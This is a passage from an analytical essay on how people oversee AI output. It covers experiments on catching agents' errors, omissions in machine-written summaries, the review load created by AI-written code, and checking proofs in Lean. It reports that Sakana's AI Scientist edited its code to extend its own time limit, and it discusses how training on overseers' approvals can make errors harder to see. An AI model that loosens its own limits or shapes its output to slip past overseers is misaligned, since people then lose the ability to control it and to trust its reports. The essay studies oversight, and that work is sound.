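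In the second study, the researchers used only questions with a correct answer and compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the question's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. When a task can be done in many acceptable ways, reasonable steps are weak evidence of a correct result, and a display that emphasises the steps can encourage people to rely on them.

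The third study tested a new interface that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Average accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the ordinary record, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

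Going by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) whether they used the ordinary record or the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

The rise in misplaced confidence may come from the green ticks that marked each completed requirement. The researchers added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. The overseer was therefore checking the agent partly against its own account, as the Patriot crews had to do with their system. The study had so few participants that most of its estimates, including the gain in speed, are very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that many participants redid the search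 themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the interface for people in more of a hurry.

### Errors, workload, people and rewards

Tasks that differ in structure usually differ in other ways too, some of which affect how many errors people catch, such as how rare the errors are. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, reports that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Machines often do structured tasks well, so an overseer of benefit payments may face an easier check than an overseer of case summaries but see so few errors that their attention lapses.

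Rare errors also make a conscientious overseer look overcautious. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and the overseer catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of the sound decisions. The overseer catches eight errors and rejects about 50 sound decisions, so about six in every seven objections are mistaken. With 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same rates would give 160 correct objections and 40 mistaken ones. An overseer who learns that the system was right after most objections will probably object less.

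Experiments usually make errors far more common than this. The maze AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, half of the agent's answers in the third browser study were wrong, and every prescribing scenario contained a dangerous drug. Participants therefore probably caught a higher share of errors than they would with a reliable system. Comparing two tasks will also mislead if the machine makes ten times as many errors in one as in the other.

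Workload can affect a job as a whole even when it doesn't affect any single check. Interruptions made no measurable difference in the prescribing experiment, but each student faced at most one per scenario, a mild burden compared with a full day of claims and a production target. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) studied complexity in a factory setting by varying how many pieces of information a decision required. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks to complete with either a conventional dashboard or a chatbot that uses a language model. The chatbot made the work feel easier and sped up the simpler tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, and neither tool consistently led to more accurate decisions. The experiment measured how well people made their own decisions, so it doesn't show whether they would have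 noticed a wrong answer from the chatbot. It does suggest that testing an interface on simple cases may overstate how much it helps with complex ones.

Expertise helps an overseer check an answer, but it doesn't remove the tendency to defer to the machine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which radiologists misread mammograms after seeing a wrong reading attributed to an AI. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Both tasks have a definite answer, which a specialist can check by looking at the image or the trace. The hotline workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, an advantage that future staff may lack.

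In one of the maze experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for a correct one. Telling people about the stakes may have less effect. *Check the box!* reports an experiment on hiring software in which some participants were warned that the system made errors, others were told that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group was told neither. In the first task, the warned group spent an average of 74 seconds on a set of detailed pages, compared with 48 for the control group and 55 for those told about their responsibility. But the warned group also spent about two minutes less than the control group on the overview. The warning seems to have shifted their attention to the detailed pages without increasing their total effort, though individual times varied so much that even this is uncertain.

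The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they had no significant effect on joint performance, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output. The maze experiments may explain the difference, because an explanation helped only when it made checking much easier than solving the maze. A study comparing structured and unstructured tasks would therefore need equally good explanations for both. This is difficult because a system can show a benefit calculation on one line but cannot show everything it left out of a summary.

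### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would change one property of a task at a time and keep the subject matter the same. For example, officials could review a system's decisions on emergency grants for tenants behind on their rent. Researchers could vary goal clarity by giving half the officials a written definition of hardship and telling the others to help those in greatest need. They could vary solution specificity by having the system either calculate a fixed sum or propose any reasonable package of help. They could vary path multiplicity by prescribing the steps of the assessment or leaving them open. Finally, they could vary verifiability by giving only some officials the landlord's record of payments, which settles whether the tenant owes the money.

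Two levels of each property give 16 versions of the task. The researchers should also vary the effort of checking by putting the relevant payment either at the top of the screen or on page 30 of a file, which doubles the number to 32. The rewards, training, number of cases and system's error rate should stay the same throughout, except in a separate comparison between frequent and rare errors. The experiment should also limit how officials can reach a decision, because an official who can approve a grant without opening the file may never encounter the difference being tested. Figliè and colleagues give the example of a shopper who flips a coin between two pairs of headphones instead of comparing the reviews.

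The researchers would plant errors of known kinds, including false facts, faulty reasoning and omissions, in otherwise sound decisions. In the versions with a vague goal, a panel with plenty of time would first have to agree on which decisions were wrong. Discarding every disputed case would make the results easier to score but would remove much of the vagueness the experiment is meant to study. It would be better to keep those cases and report separately how often the officials agree with one another.

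The main outcomes would be the detection rate (*d*), the false rejection rate (*f*), the time spent and the officials' confidence. The two rates combine into a standard measure of how well someone tells good decisions from bad, *d′* = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. An official who catches 80 per cent of errors and rejects 30 per cent of sound decisions has a *d′* of about 1.4. One who catches 60 per cent and rejects 10 per cent has a *d′* of about 1.5, which is slightly better, despite missing twice as many errors. The officials should also decide some cases without the system, so that researchers can separate skill at the task from skill at checking.

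To distinguish a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent at the usual levels of statistical significance and power, such an experiment would need about 390 wrong decisions in each of the two groups, and more if each official reviewed several. The third browser study had 24 for each interface. If only 2 per cent of decisions were wrong, each group would need 19,500 decisions to include 390 errors, which helps explain why most experiments use unrealistically high error rates. An agency that already reviews thousands of cases a month could plant errors in its ordinary work more cheaply, provided someone removed them before they affected a claimant.

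If officials with the payment record had a higher *d′* even when the check took as long as it did in the 30-page file, premise (2) would hold for verifiability. If their *d′* was higher only when the check was quick, the time needed to check would explain the result better than the structure of the task. The other three properties would each need the same test, and any that made no difference should be dropped from the measure of task structure.

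## How the tasks given to general-purpose AI differ

Most of the experiments on checking gave people one answer at a time, such as a drug to prescribe or a way out of a maze. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, attempts many kinds of task on request, and much of its output is open-ended text or a series of actions. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, that a new use for such a model takes little more than writing a prompt. A narrow classifier, such as a system that decides whether two photographs show the same face, does one job, which its developers had to define before building the system.

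### The four properties compared

Developers settle a classifier's goal early because they train it on examples with known answers and measure its errors against those answers. The goal can still be wrong. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County predicted whether a child would be removed from home, not whether the child would come to harm. But everyone could at least find out what the tool was predicting.

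The user of a language model may describe a task in a single sentence. Researchers from Data & Society watched a computational biology laboratory decide how much detail to put in its prompts when it tested AI agents on routine analyses. A short prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the method open. A long prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The supervisor worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the instructions, so that success would reveal little about the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one. Outside a laboratory, a detailed request gives the overseer a standard for judging the result, but writing it takes some of the time that the agent was meant to save. The user may then revise the goal after seeing the results, like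 the participant who settled for five tuna recipes out of six.

A classifier applies the same procedure to every case, whereas an agent chooses its own steps and may change them as it works. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the laboratory's margin of error. The team found the mistake only by going through the agent's work.

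This case qualifies the earlier point that path multiplicity matters mainly when an overseer has no test for the result. The laboratory had a test, and the answer passed it. But the team wanted to know whether scientists could trust the agent with new data, and a method that is right by luck can't be relied on for that. If an organisation intends to reuse a procedure, the overseer has to approve it as well as the result.

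Solution specificity differs most clearly. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so developers can count a classifier's errors and compare the error rates for different ethnic groups. A written assessment has many acceptable versions, and Relins and Birks observe that it can mislead by omitting evidence or giving some of it too much weight, even if every statement in it is true. Bias is also harder to measure in prose. A model might describe one man's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a reviewer would have to read many assessments closely to notice the pattern.

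Narrow tools have less of an advantage on verifiability, since even the court prediction, which scored only 2, could come from one. A narrow tool's main strength is its record over many cases. An overseer can often verify a single output of a language model, but may have to read all of the model's input to do so.

Agents can also produce a long record of their work, which is hard to verify even when their answer is easy to check. Data & Society cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. An overseer would need a long time to work out from these messages why the agents did what they did, but could check their answer with a list of birthplaces and a map.

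Relins and Birks classify systems by the model inside them, so anything built on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose, even if its task is narrow. This is reasonable for anticipating how a system might fail, but an overseer can't use it to judge how hard the output is to check. For example, if a language model copies dates of birth from forms into a database, a clerk can check each one at a glance. Premise (3) therefore holds for open-ended writing and analysis, and for much of what agents do, but not for everything a general-purpose model produces.

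### What an omission looks like

Suppose an asylum applicant tells an interviewer that a militia threatened her, that the police turned her away when she asked for help, and that she fled a month later. A language model summarises this as "A local militia threatened the applicant, and she left the country a month later." The summary contains nothing false, but it omits the police's refusal to help, which could decide the claim because asylum often depends on whether the applicant's own state would have protected her.

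Now suppose that a second applicant received the same threats and left after a month, and that nothing else of importance came up in her interview. The same sentence would be a fair summary of her account. A reviewer who sees only the summaries has no grounds for treating the two cases differently, because the text is identical. If the reviewer objects to a third of such summaries, the detection rate and the false rejection rate will both be a third on average, and *d′* will be zero. More care or training can't change this, because the reviewer needs information from outside the summary.

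A reader can sometimes detect an omission from the summary alone, because the missing fact is mentioned again elsewhere. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes of medical consultations and found that 32 per cent of the facts it traced appeared in more than one place. If the asylum summary later mentioned "the refusal of the police", a careful reader would wonder what had happened. An experienced caseworker might also notice if the police didn't appear at all, but would have to check the transcript to find out whether the model left them out or the applicant never mentioned them.

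Having the transcript isn't always enough to catch errors either. Fox and colleagues studied software that drafts clinical notes from consultations, and cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors. They planted one error in a copy of each accurate note, gave both versions and the transcript to other language models acting as judges, and measured how often the judges scored the faulty note lower. Across eight ways of setting up the judges, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, with 0.5 being chance. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave no statement in the note for the judge to check against the transcript.

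Many automated checks have the same weakness. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) notes that the usual accuracy measures test whether the source supports what a summary contains, so a summary can pass while leaving out a vital condition. Such tests can still be good at checking the statements that are included. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to the work by Fox and colleagues, cites a checker that agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in machine-written hospital summaries.

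People may not share the machines' difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another experiment with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A doctor can also check a note against their memory of the consultation, but an official reading a summary of someone else's interview has no such memory to use.

Human summaries have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind in the one collection they broke down by type. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can properly leave things out. Officials were therefore relying on incomplete summaries long before GPT-4o. But when a model writes the summary, there may be no one who has read the whole file and can answer questions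 about it, as there is when a colleague writes it.

### Is review by a person incoherent?

Relins and Birks turn this difficulty into a general argument against relying on a human in the loop. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A narrow tool and its reviewer do different jobs. The tool produces a score with a known error rate, and the reviewer adds context that the tool lacks and makes the decision.
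2. General-purpose AI does the reviewer's own job of reading and analysing.
3. To find an error in its analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
4. A reviewer who can do that doesn't need the system, and a reviewer who can't is unable to verify its output.
5. An organisation therefore cannot have both the full saving of time and a meaningful review.

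They conclude that human review is workable for narrow tools but incoherent for many of the tasks police forces want to give general-purpose AI.

The account of narrow tools is too favourable, since people reviewing systems that outperformed them often made the decisions worse. In this account, the reviewer of a narrow tool also faces an easier test, having only to decide whether a score makes sense in context, while the reviewer of a summary has to find its errors. A caseworker could apply the easier test to a summary of an interview she conducted by asking whether it fits what she remembers.

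Finding an error doesn't always require the whole analysis. A reviewer can follow a reference to page 14 and see that a date is wrong without knowing anything else about the case. It is much more plausible that the whole analysis is needed to find omissions or to judge the overall balance of the evidence.

A system can still save time for a reviewer who could do the work without it. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the task, *C* the time needed to check the system's output, *p* the share of outputs that need repair and *R* the time a repair takes. The average saving is *T* − *C* − *pR*. Suppose that reading a case file takes 40 minutes and summarising it takes another 20, that a full check of a machine-written summary takes 45 minutes, and that 9 per cent of summaries need 20 minutes of repair. The official saves about 13 minutes a file, compared with 60 for signing the summary unread,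 so checking and repair take up more than three quarters of the possible saving. They would take up very little of it for the change to the payment system, which took a month to write and an afternoon to test.

Organisations therefore face a trade-off, and its severity depends on the task. "Incoherent" is a fair description if checking takes nearly as long as doing the work and the organisation has already budgeted for the whole saving.

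An organisation could check a sample thoroughly instead of checking everything. If officials reread 100 files and find nine faulty summaries, the true rate is probably between about 5 and 16 per cent. This may be enough to decide whether to keep using the tool, but it doesn't help the people whose files weren't in the sample. With 10,000 summaries and a true rate of 9 per cent, about 890 faulty ones would go unchecked. A sample of 100 would also miss a fault that affects one summary in a thousand about nine times out of ten. The organisation would need a new sample after each significant update because, as Relins and Birks point out, an assessment of one version of a model may not hold for the next. Sampling is good systemic oversight, but it can't replace a review that the law requires for every decision.

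Another reply is to check every output, but only for the claims that matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that does this for hospital summaries. The software ranks the sentences in a patient's record by how likely they are to belong in a summary, keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked, and shows the reviewer any that the summary doesn't cover. Keeping more sentences finds more omissions but gives the reviewer more to read. The software learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries, so it may also learn to omit what clinicians habitually omit.

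Fox and colleagues also improved detection by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their two versions of this method flagged 25 and 37 per cent of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 3 and 6 per cent of the accurate ones, so a reviewer who relied on either version would still miss most of the faulty notes. What matters in a summary can also change after someone has checked it. Relins and Birks describe an incident summary that seems routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

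The most promising reply is to use general-purpose AI mainly for tasks whose results remain easy to check. The biology laboratory had such a check for an agent that tracked the legs of walking flies. The left and right legs should alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions, and a scientist can see at once if they don't. Easy checks like this are valuable, but they don't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video while the graph still looks plausible. Relins and Birks likewise cite research in which code that passed automated tests was often still unfit for use.

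Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where these can do the job, and pausing, rather than banning, the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers know how to evaluate it for particular police tasks. The pause makes most sense for open-ended assessments of people, but it would also stop a police force from using a language model to copy dates of birth, even though a clerk could easily check the results.

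### Fluent text, chains of actions and training for approval

Two summaries can have the same scores for task structure and still differ in how easy their errors are to notice. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial note-writing products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Clumsy writing can prompt a reader to check more closely, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the changes to training and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

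With agents, the overseer also has to assess a chain of actions. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 67 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and the agent doesn't correct them. A later step can also build on an earlier mistake or do something irreversible, such as deleting a file. Data & Society gives the example of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who reviewed only the findings might not have noticed this.

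The overseer may therefore have to watch the agent at work. Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop reading them closely. They argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills an overseer needs. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but the evidence for lasting harm is still early and relies partly on users' own reports.

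Training may make errors harder to find. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their output, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that approvals from tired overseers will reward text that is easy to approve. Suppose a system makes 50 false statements and 50 omissions, and an overseer catches 80 per cent of the false statements but only 20 per cent of the omissions. The overseer approves 10 false statements and 40 omissions. If training on these approvals leaves the system making only as many errors of each kind as the overseer approved, it will next make 10 false statements and 40 omissions. The overseer, though as careful as before, will then catch 32 per cent of the errors instead of 50 per cent. Fewer errors will get through, 34 instead of 50, but an organisation that relied on the old detection rate would overestimate the share its overseer catches.

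Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened in a deployed system. Their remedies include asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related changes into a single review, and moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers' detection rate is falling. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff.

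### Twice as much code for people to review

The volume of output can overwhelm overseers even when each item is fairly easy to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the codebase. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for the whole increase, since the researchers' preferred estimate is that it multiplied output by about 1.5.

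By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The total had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total had grown, these figures imply that people commented on more pull requests than before, but also that roughly nine times as many received no human review.

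Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. On a favourable reading, much of the earlier human review was unnecessary, and automated checks can take its place because code is relatively easy to verify. Other details support this reading. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that changes from four out of five agents drew more comments on average than changes from people. More comments may mean closer attention, but they may also mean that the changes had more problems or were more complex.

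On a less favourable reading, merge and revert rates stayed steady partly because fewer people were checking the changes. Reviewers who read less find fewer reasons to reject a change, and nobody reverts a faulty change until someone notices the fault. If the share of faulty changes doubled while the share of faults noticed halved, the revert rate would stay the same. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage.

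The favourable reading is convincing for obvious faults, such as a payment page that stops working. It is much less convincing for a security flaw that may go unnoticed for years. The company could learn more by having experts closely examine a random sample of merged changes that no person had reviewed.

The decline in human review may extend beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed the public code of 224 organisations and found that human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Differences between the people who submit the changes may therefore explain much of the gap.

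### What to add to the four properties

Some recent frameworks use a longer list. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, describe work shared between a person and an AI system along eight dimensions. One, how well the task is defined, corresponds roughly to goal clarity. Another, how well the output is defined, combines solution specificity with part of verifiability. A third is how much the process and the output need auditing. The other five are who has the authority to decide, whether the AI replaces or complements human effort, whether the work is digital or physical, how customised the AI system is, and what kind of person uses it.

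Auditing the process separately from the output helps with cases like the fruit flies, where a wrong process produced output that looked right. But Doshi and Moore record how much auditing a task requires, which can differ from how much is feasible. An asylum summary, for example, needs a thorough audit but is very hard to audit. Their dimensions do not directly cover the overseer's workload or training on approvals, and they accept that their list may be incomplete.

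The four properties describe what an overseer would have to establish, but they leave out much of what determines whether the overseer can establish it. At least four more factors seem worth adding.

| Addition | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Time for a proper check compared with the time a person needs for the task | 45 minutes against 60 for the case summary |
| Visibility of errors | Whether each kind of error leaves a sign in what the overseer sees | No sign of the missing visit to the police |
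| Load | Number of decisions per overseer and time available for each | Twice as many pull requests for each reviewer |
| Dependence | How many later steps rely on a decision, and whether anyone can undo them | Labels on the wrong frames of the fly video |

None of these four problems is unique to general-purpose AI. The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, and a benefits office can overload its staff with simple calculations. General-purpose AI tends to make all four worse at once, because it quickly produces long, fluent output and can act on its own results. Visibility may also change with each round of training, so an organisation would have to reassess it after an update.

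Only the effort of checking is arguably a property of the task itself, and even that depends on the tools available. The other factors depend largely on the system and the workplace, so averaging them with the four original scores would hide what an organisation needs to fix. The evidence for these factors is also uneven. The maze experiments directly support including the effort of checking, and a reviewer plainly cannot see an omission that leaves no trace. The evidence for load comes mainly from what happened to review at one company, where nobody measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

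## Changing a task so that its results can be checked

The payment-code change scored 6 for verifiability when the overseer had tests to run, but only 2 or 3 when the overseer had to judge the code by reading it. The purpose of the change was the same in both cases. An organisation can therefore design part of a task's structure by splitting the task into parts, fixing the requirements before work starts, requiring output that includes supporting evidence, or giving the overseer help from another AI system. The table shows how each method usually affects the four properties.

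| Method | Goal clarity | Path multiplicity | Solution specificity | Verifiability | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Rises for each part | Falls if the parts have a fixed order | Rises for each part | Rises for the parts, less for the whole | More results to check, errors where parts join |
| Fixing the requirements | Rises | Unchanged unless the requirements prescribe a method | Often rises | Rises if someone can test the requirements | Time, cases nobody foresaw |
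| Requiring evidence | Unchanged, though a formal proof needs an exact statement | Unchanged, but matters less | Unchanged | Rises | Producing the evidence, confirming that it is relevant |
| Help from another AI | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises if the helper finds errors the overseer would miss | False alarms, errors that both systems share |

### Splitting a task and fixing its requirements

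Splitting a task into parts, or decomposition, helps when the parts can be checked against standards that the whole lacks. The Home Office could have a language model fill in a form about an asylum interview: who threatened the applicant, when she left, whether she asked the police for help and what they did. Each question has few acceptable answers. If the model leaves out the police's refusal to help, the overseer sees an empty box or a wrong answer, whereas a free-form summary would show no sign of the omission.

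But a form can't cover everything. If it has no question about the applicant's health, nobody will learn from it that an illness explains her confusion about dates. Parts that are each correct can also combine into a wrong result, as when one part of a benefit calculation produces a monthly income and the next treats it as weekly. Small error rates also add up, as they do over an agent's steps. If each of ten answers has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and an overseer catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers, about 4 per cent of forms will still contain an error.

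Fixing the requirements in advance gives the overseer a standard that doesn't change after the output arrives. Someone who knows the work has to write them, so this is worthwhile mainly when many decisions share the same requirements. A specification that takes 40 hours to write and saves ten minutes per check saves time overall only after 240 checks. Someone must also judge whether the requirements are right, but only once for the whole class of decisions.

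### A specification for the payment system

Suppose a benefits agency fixes the requirements before anyone changes the code that sometimes pays a claim twice. It could proceed as follows.

1. An official defines a duplicate as a second claim by the same person for the same benefit and period.
2. The official lists cases with the right payment for each. If a £400 claim for March arrives twice, the system should pay £400 once. If the claimant corrects the claim to £450, it should pay a further £50. If two sisters at one address each claim £400, it should pay both.
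3. The official adds a general rule that nobody may receive more than the amount due for any benefit and period.
4. The overseer runs these tests on the old code. The duplicate claim should fail, because otherwise the test doesn't detect the fault. The sisters' claims should pass.
5. A programmer or an AI system changes the code, and the overseer runs the tests again. The overseer also runs last year's claims through both versions and lists the payments that differ.

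If 60 payments out of 200,000 differ, the overseer needs to examine only those 60. This is a bounded check, meaning one that takes much less effort and skill than the task itself. The overseer has to know the benefit rules but not the programming language.

Goal clarity might rise from 5 to 7 and verifiability from 6 to 7. Path multiplicity stays at 7 and solution specificity at 2, because programmers can still write the change in many ways. The average therefore rises only from 3.5 to 4.25, which is below the court prediction's 4.75. This makes the average a poor measure of how much a redesign has helped.

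The specification also doesn't cover a claimant who changes her name and receives a second identity number. The system will treat her as two people, so the new code may pay her twice and still pass every test.

### Output that carries its own evidence

A system can supply evidence with its answer, such as references, test results or a proof that a machine can check. References let an overseer trace what a summary contains, though not what it omits. A machine-checked proof is much stronger evidence because a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Mathematicians write such proofs in programming languages such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel does the checking.

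On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the publication of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

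Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had a Lean proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

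This comparison can't show how many errors Lean prevents, because OpenAI may have formalised the results easiest to formalise, and nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even specialists find such errors hard to spot. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says this was one lesson from the first round of First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research problems.

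Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page, to formalise OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours. The estimate rests on a guess about how much harder research papers are to formalise than textbooks, and 17 hours on an unknown number of machines isn't comparable with hours of human work. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would take one person more than six years full-time.

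A checker can also confirm a proof that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Lean's developer ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians then confirmed the steps with several checkers.

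Such a check takes little human effort, but it can need a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker determines whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. It can be wrong if its kernel has a bug, and Lean has had bugs. But Hindustan Times points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what they meant.

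Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, every program satisfies the statement "the program never overpays a claimant who is both over and under 65", because no such claimant exists.

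According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper might have assumed it did.

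Comparing the two statements can itself take a long time. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof counts as evidence because a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

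The checked proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in its Navier–Stokes paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the proofs are distinct, the check supports the theorem but not the paper's reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues also argue mathematically that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is harder than any computational problem. That result applies to a method that would work for every text, so it doesn't rule out an expert confirming a particular translation.

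Even a faithful formal proof can answer a different question from the one people asked. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists mathematically. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description accepts only if the solver also proves other properties. No proof checker can resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the problem requires.

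In public administration, a formal proof could show that a program follows the encoded benefit rules for every possible claim, but not that those rules match the statute or that the income in a claimant's file is correct. An interview summary is even harder to check formally, because nobody has formally defined what makes one complete.

### Help from another AI system

An overseer without time to search a whole file may still be able to judge a specific complaint. In critique, a second AI system lists possible faults in an output and where to find them. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before the overseer. Suppose one system says the summary of an asylum case is complete, and the other quotes page 14 of the transcript, where the applicant describes how the police turned her away, which the summary leaves out. The overseer then has to read only that page and decide whether the omission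 matters.

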